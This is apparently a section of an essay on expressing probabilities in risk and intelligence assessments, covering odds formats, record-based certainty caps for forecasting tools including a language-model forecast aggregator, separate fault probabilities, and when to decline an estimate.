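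Analysts could give odds for rare events. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, put an American's annual risk of dying in a terrorist attack at 1 in 3.5 million, and in a flood at 1 in 8 million. Most readers would struggle to tell these risks apart if they were written as 0.00003 percent and 0.00001 percent. A scale with steps at 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 would be coarse, but rounding to the nearest step would introduce an error of at most a factor of about three. The 1 percent floor overstates the risk at each of the 1,000 sites by a factor of 100.

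Odds look more exact than they are, though. It takes about 30,000 independent cases without a failure to support a claim of 1 in 10,000. The format can also change the answer, since people asked to fill in "1 in X" often give far lower figures for rare risks than people asked for a percentage. An agency would need to pick one format for collecting estimates and test it, or switching forms could make the threat appear to change.

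Analysts can sometimes estimate the odds from past events. If the 1,000 sites have had one attack between them in ten years, the rate is one attack per 10,000 site-years. This estimate rests on a single attack and is of little use if the enemy has just changed tactics, but it is a much better starting point than an arbitrary 1 percent.

### Limits that depend on the record

An agency could cap each tool's stated certainty at the level its record supports, instead of giving every tool the same cap. By the rule of three, 300 independent near-certain claims without a miss would allow a cap of 99 percent, and 3,000 would allow 99.9 percent. A new tool would start with a lower cap, which the agency could raise as the tool's record improved.

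Tiwari and colleagues built a forecasting system that works somewhat like this. It combines language models' forecasts with an existing forecast, such as a betting market price. Until 150 earlier questions have been settled, it passes on the existing forecast unchanged. After that, it uses past outcomes to weight each source, and it recalibrates the result once it has 150 of its own past forecasts to learn from. It uses only outcomes that were known when it made each forecast. On 4,974 questions, the best language model alone had a Brier score 24.9 percent worse than the recalibrated existing forecast, but combining the sources according to their records gave a score 3.4 percent better than that forecast.

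A forecasting record can also justify moving closer to certainty than a fixed cap may allow. The Good Judgment Project moved its volunteers' combined forecasts closer to certainty by raising the odds to a power estimated from data, much as Mandel and Barnes did with the Canadian forecasts. Mellers and colleagues report that the full method, which also gave more weight to recent forecasts and better forecasters, beat a simple average by as much as 60 percent.

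Recalibrating forecasts against past results can produce unjustified certainty. The method Tiwari and colleagues use replaces a forecast with the rate at which events happened after similar past forecasts. If every event in the highest group happened, the method returns exactly 100 percent, however small the group. Even 150 successes in a row would support only about 98 percent, so the developer has to add a limit based on the number of cases.

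The larger difficulty is collecting enough cases. Few tools will make thousands of independent near-certain claims before their makers replace them, so most would probably never reach 99.9 percent. This may frustrate their makers, but it accurately reflects what anyone knows about the tools.

### Reporting the chance of a fault separately

A tool's calculation and the chance that the tool is faulty are different kinds of doubt, and a cap mixes them together. The tool could report both. For the missile launcher, it might give a 99.8 percent chance that all twenty matches are right if it is working properly, and a 1 percent chance that it is not. Even if a faulty tool always got the answer wrong, the overall probability would be:

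0.998 × 0.99 ≈ 98.8 percent

The 99 percent cap gave 82 percent because it counted the risk of a fault twenty times. A flaw in the tool would probably affect all the matches together, so it should be counted once. Separating the two figures also helps the decision-maker see how to reduce the doubt. If most of the remaining risk is that the software confuses two types of vehicle, more photographs won't help much, but asking someone to check a few matches by hand might.

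The chance of a fault is the figure people know least about. A tool's maker has a reason to understate it, and an analyst with no record to go on can only guess. The decision-maker also needs to know how likely the conclusion would be if the tool were faulty, which makes three figures instead of one. Since analysts and readers already confuse likelihood with confidence, many would probably confuse these too. For a busy official, it would be better to put the combined figure in the main text and the three separate figures underneath.

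### Declining to give a number

Sometimes the best answer is that nobody knows. Friedman and colleagues quote the economist John Maynard Keynes, who wrote in 1937 that for some matters there is no scientific basis for calculating a probability: "We simply do not know." *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes a similar case about estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe for humanity. Forecasters usually start from how often similar events have happened, and the essay argues that there are no suitable events to count. It argues that such forecasts are acceptable as research but that governments should not base policy on them. An intelligence service has the same problem when it estimates the chance that a state will be the first to use some new weapon.

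Friedman and colleagues reply, with good reason, that nobody can sensibly support a risky decision without believing that it is likely enough to succeed, so refusing to estimate the probability does not remove it from the decision. An official who turns down a precaution is acting as if the risk were too low to justify it. If analysts don't give an estimate, someone who has probably seen less of the evidence has to make one, perhaps without realising it.

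Instead of an exact figure, a tool can often give a useful bound. Suppose the evidence shows only that a risk is below 1 percent. An official can then reject a precaution that is worth taking only if the risk is above 2 percent. If the threshold is 1 in 10,000, the bound isn't enough, and the tool should report that it can't settle the question. When a tool has a floor of 1 percent, the official can't tell whether "1 percent" is an estimate or just the lowest number available.

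When the tool can't give even a bound, it can pass the question to someone else, much as the system built by Tiwari and colleagues relies on the existing forecast until it has enough history. The agency then has to count the questions the tool declines, because a tool that answers 900 easy questions and declines 100 hard ones can have a perfect record and be of no help when officials need it most. The page should also show clearly that the tool has declined, since an official who sees no warning about a site may assume that the site is safe.
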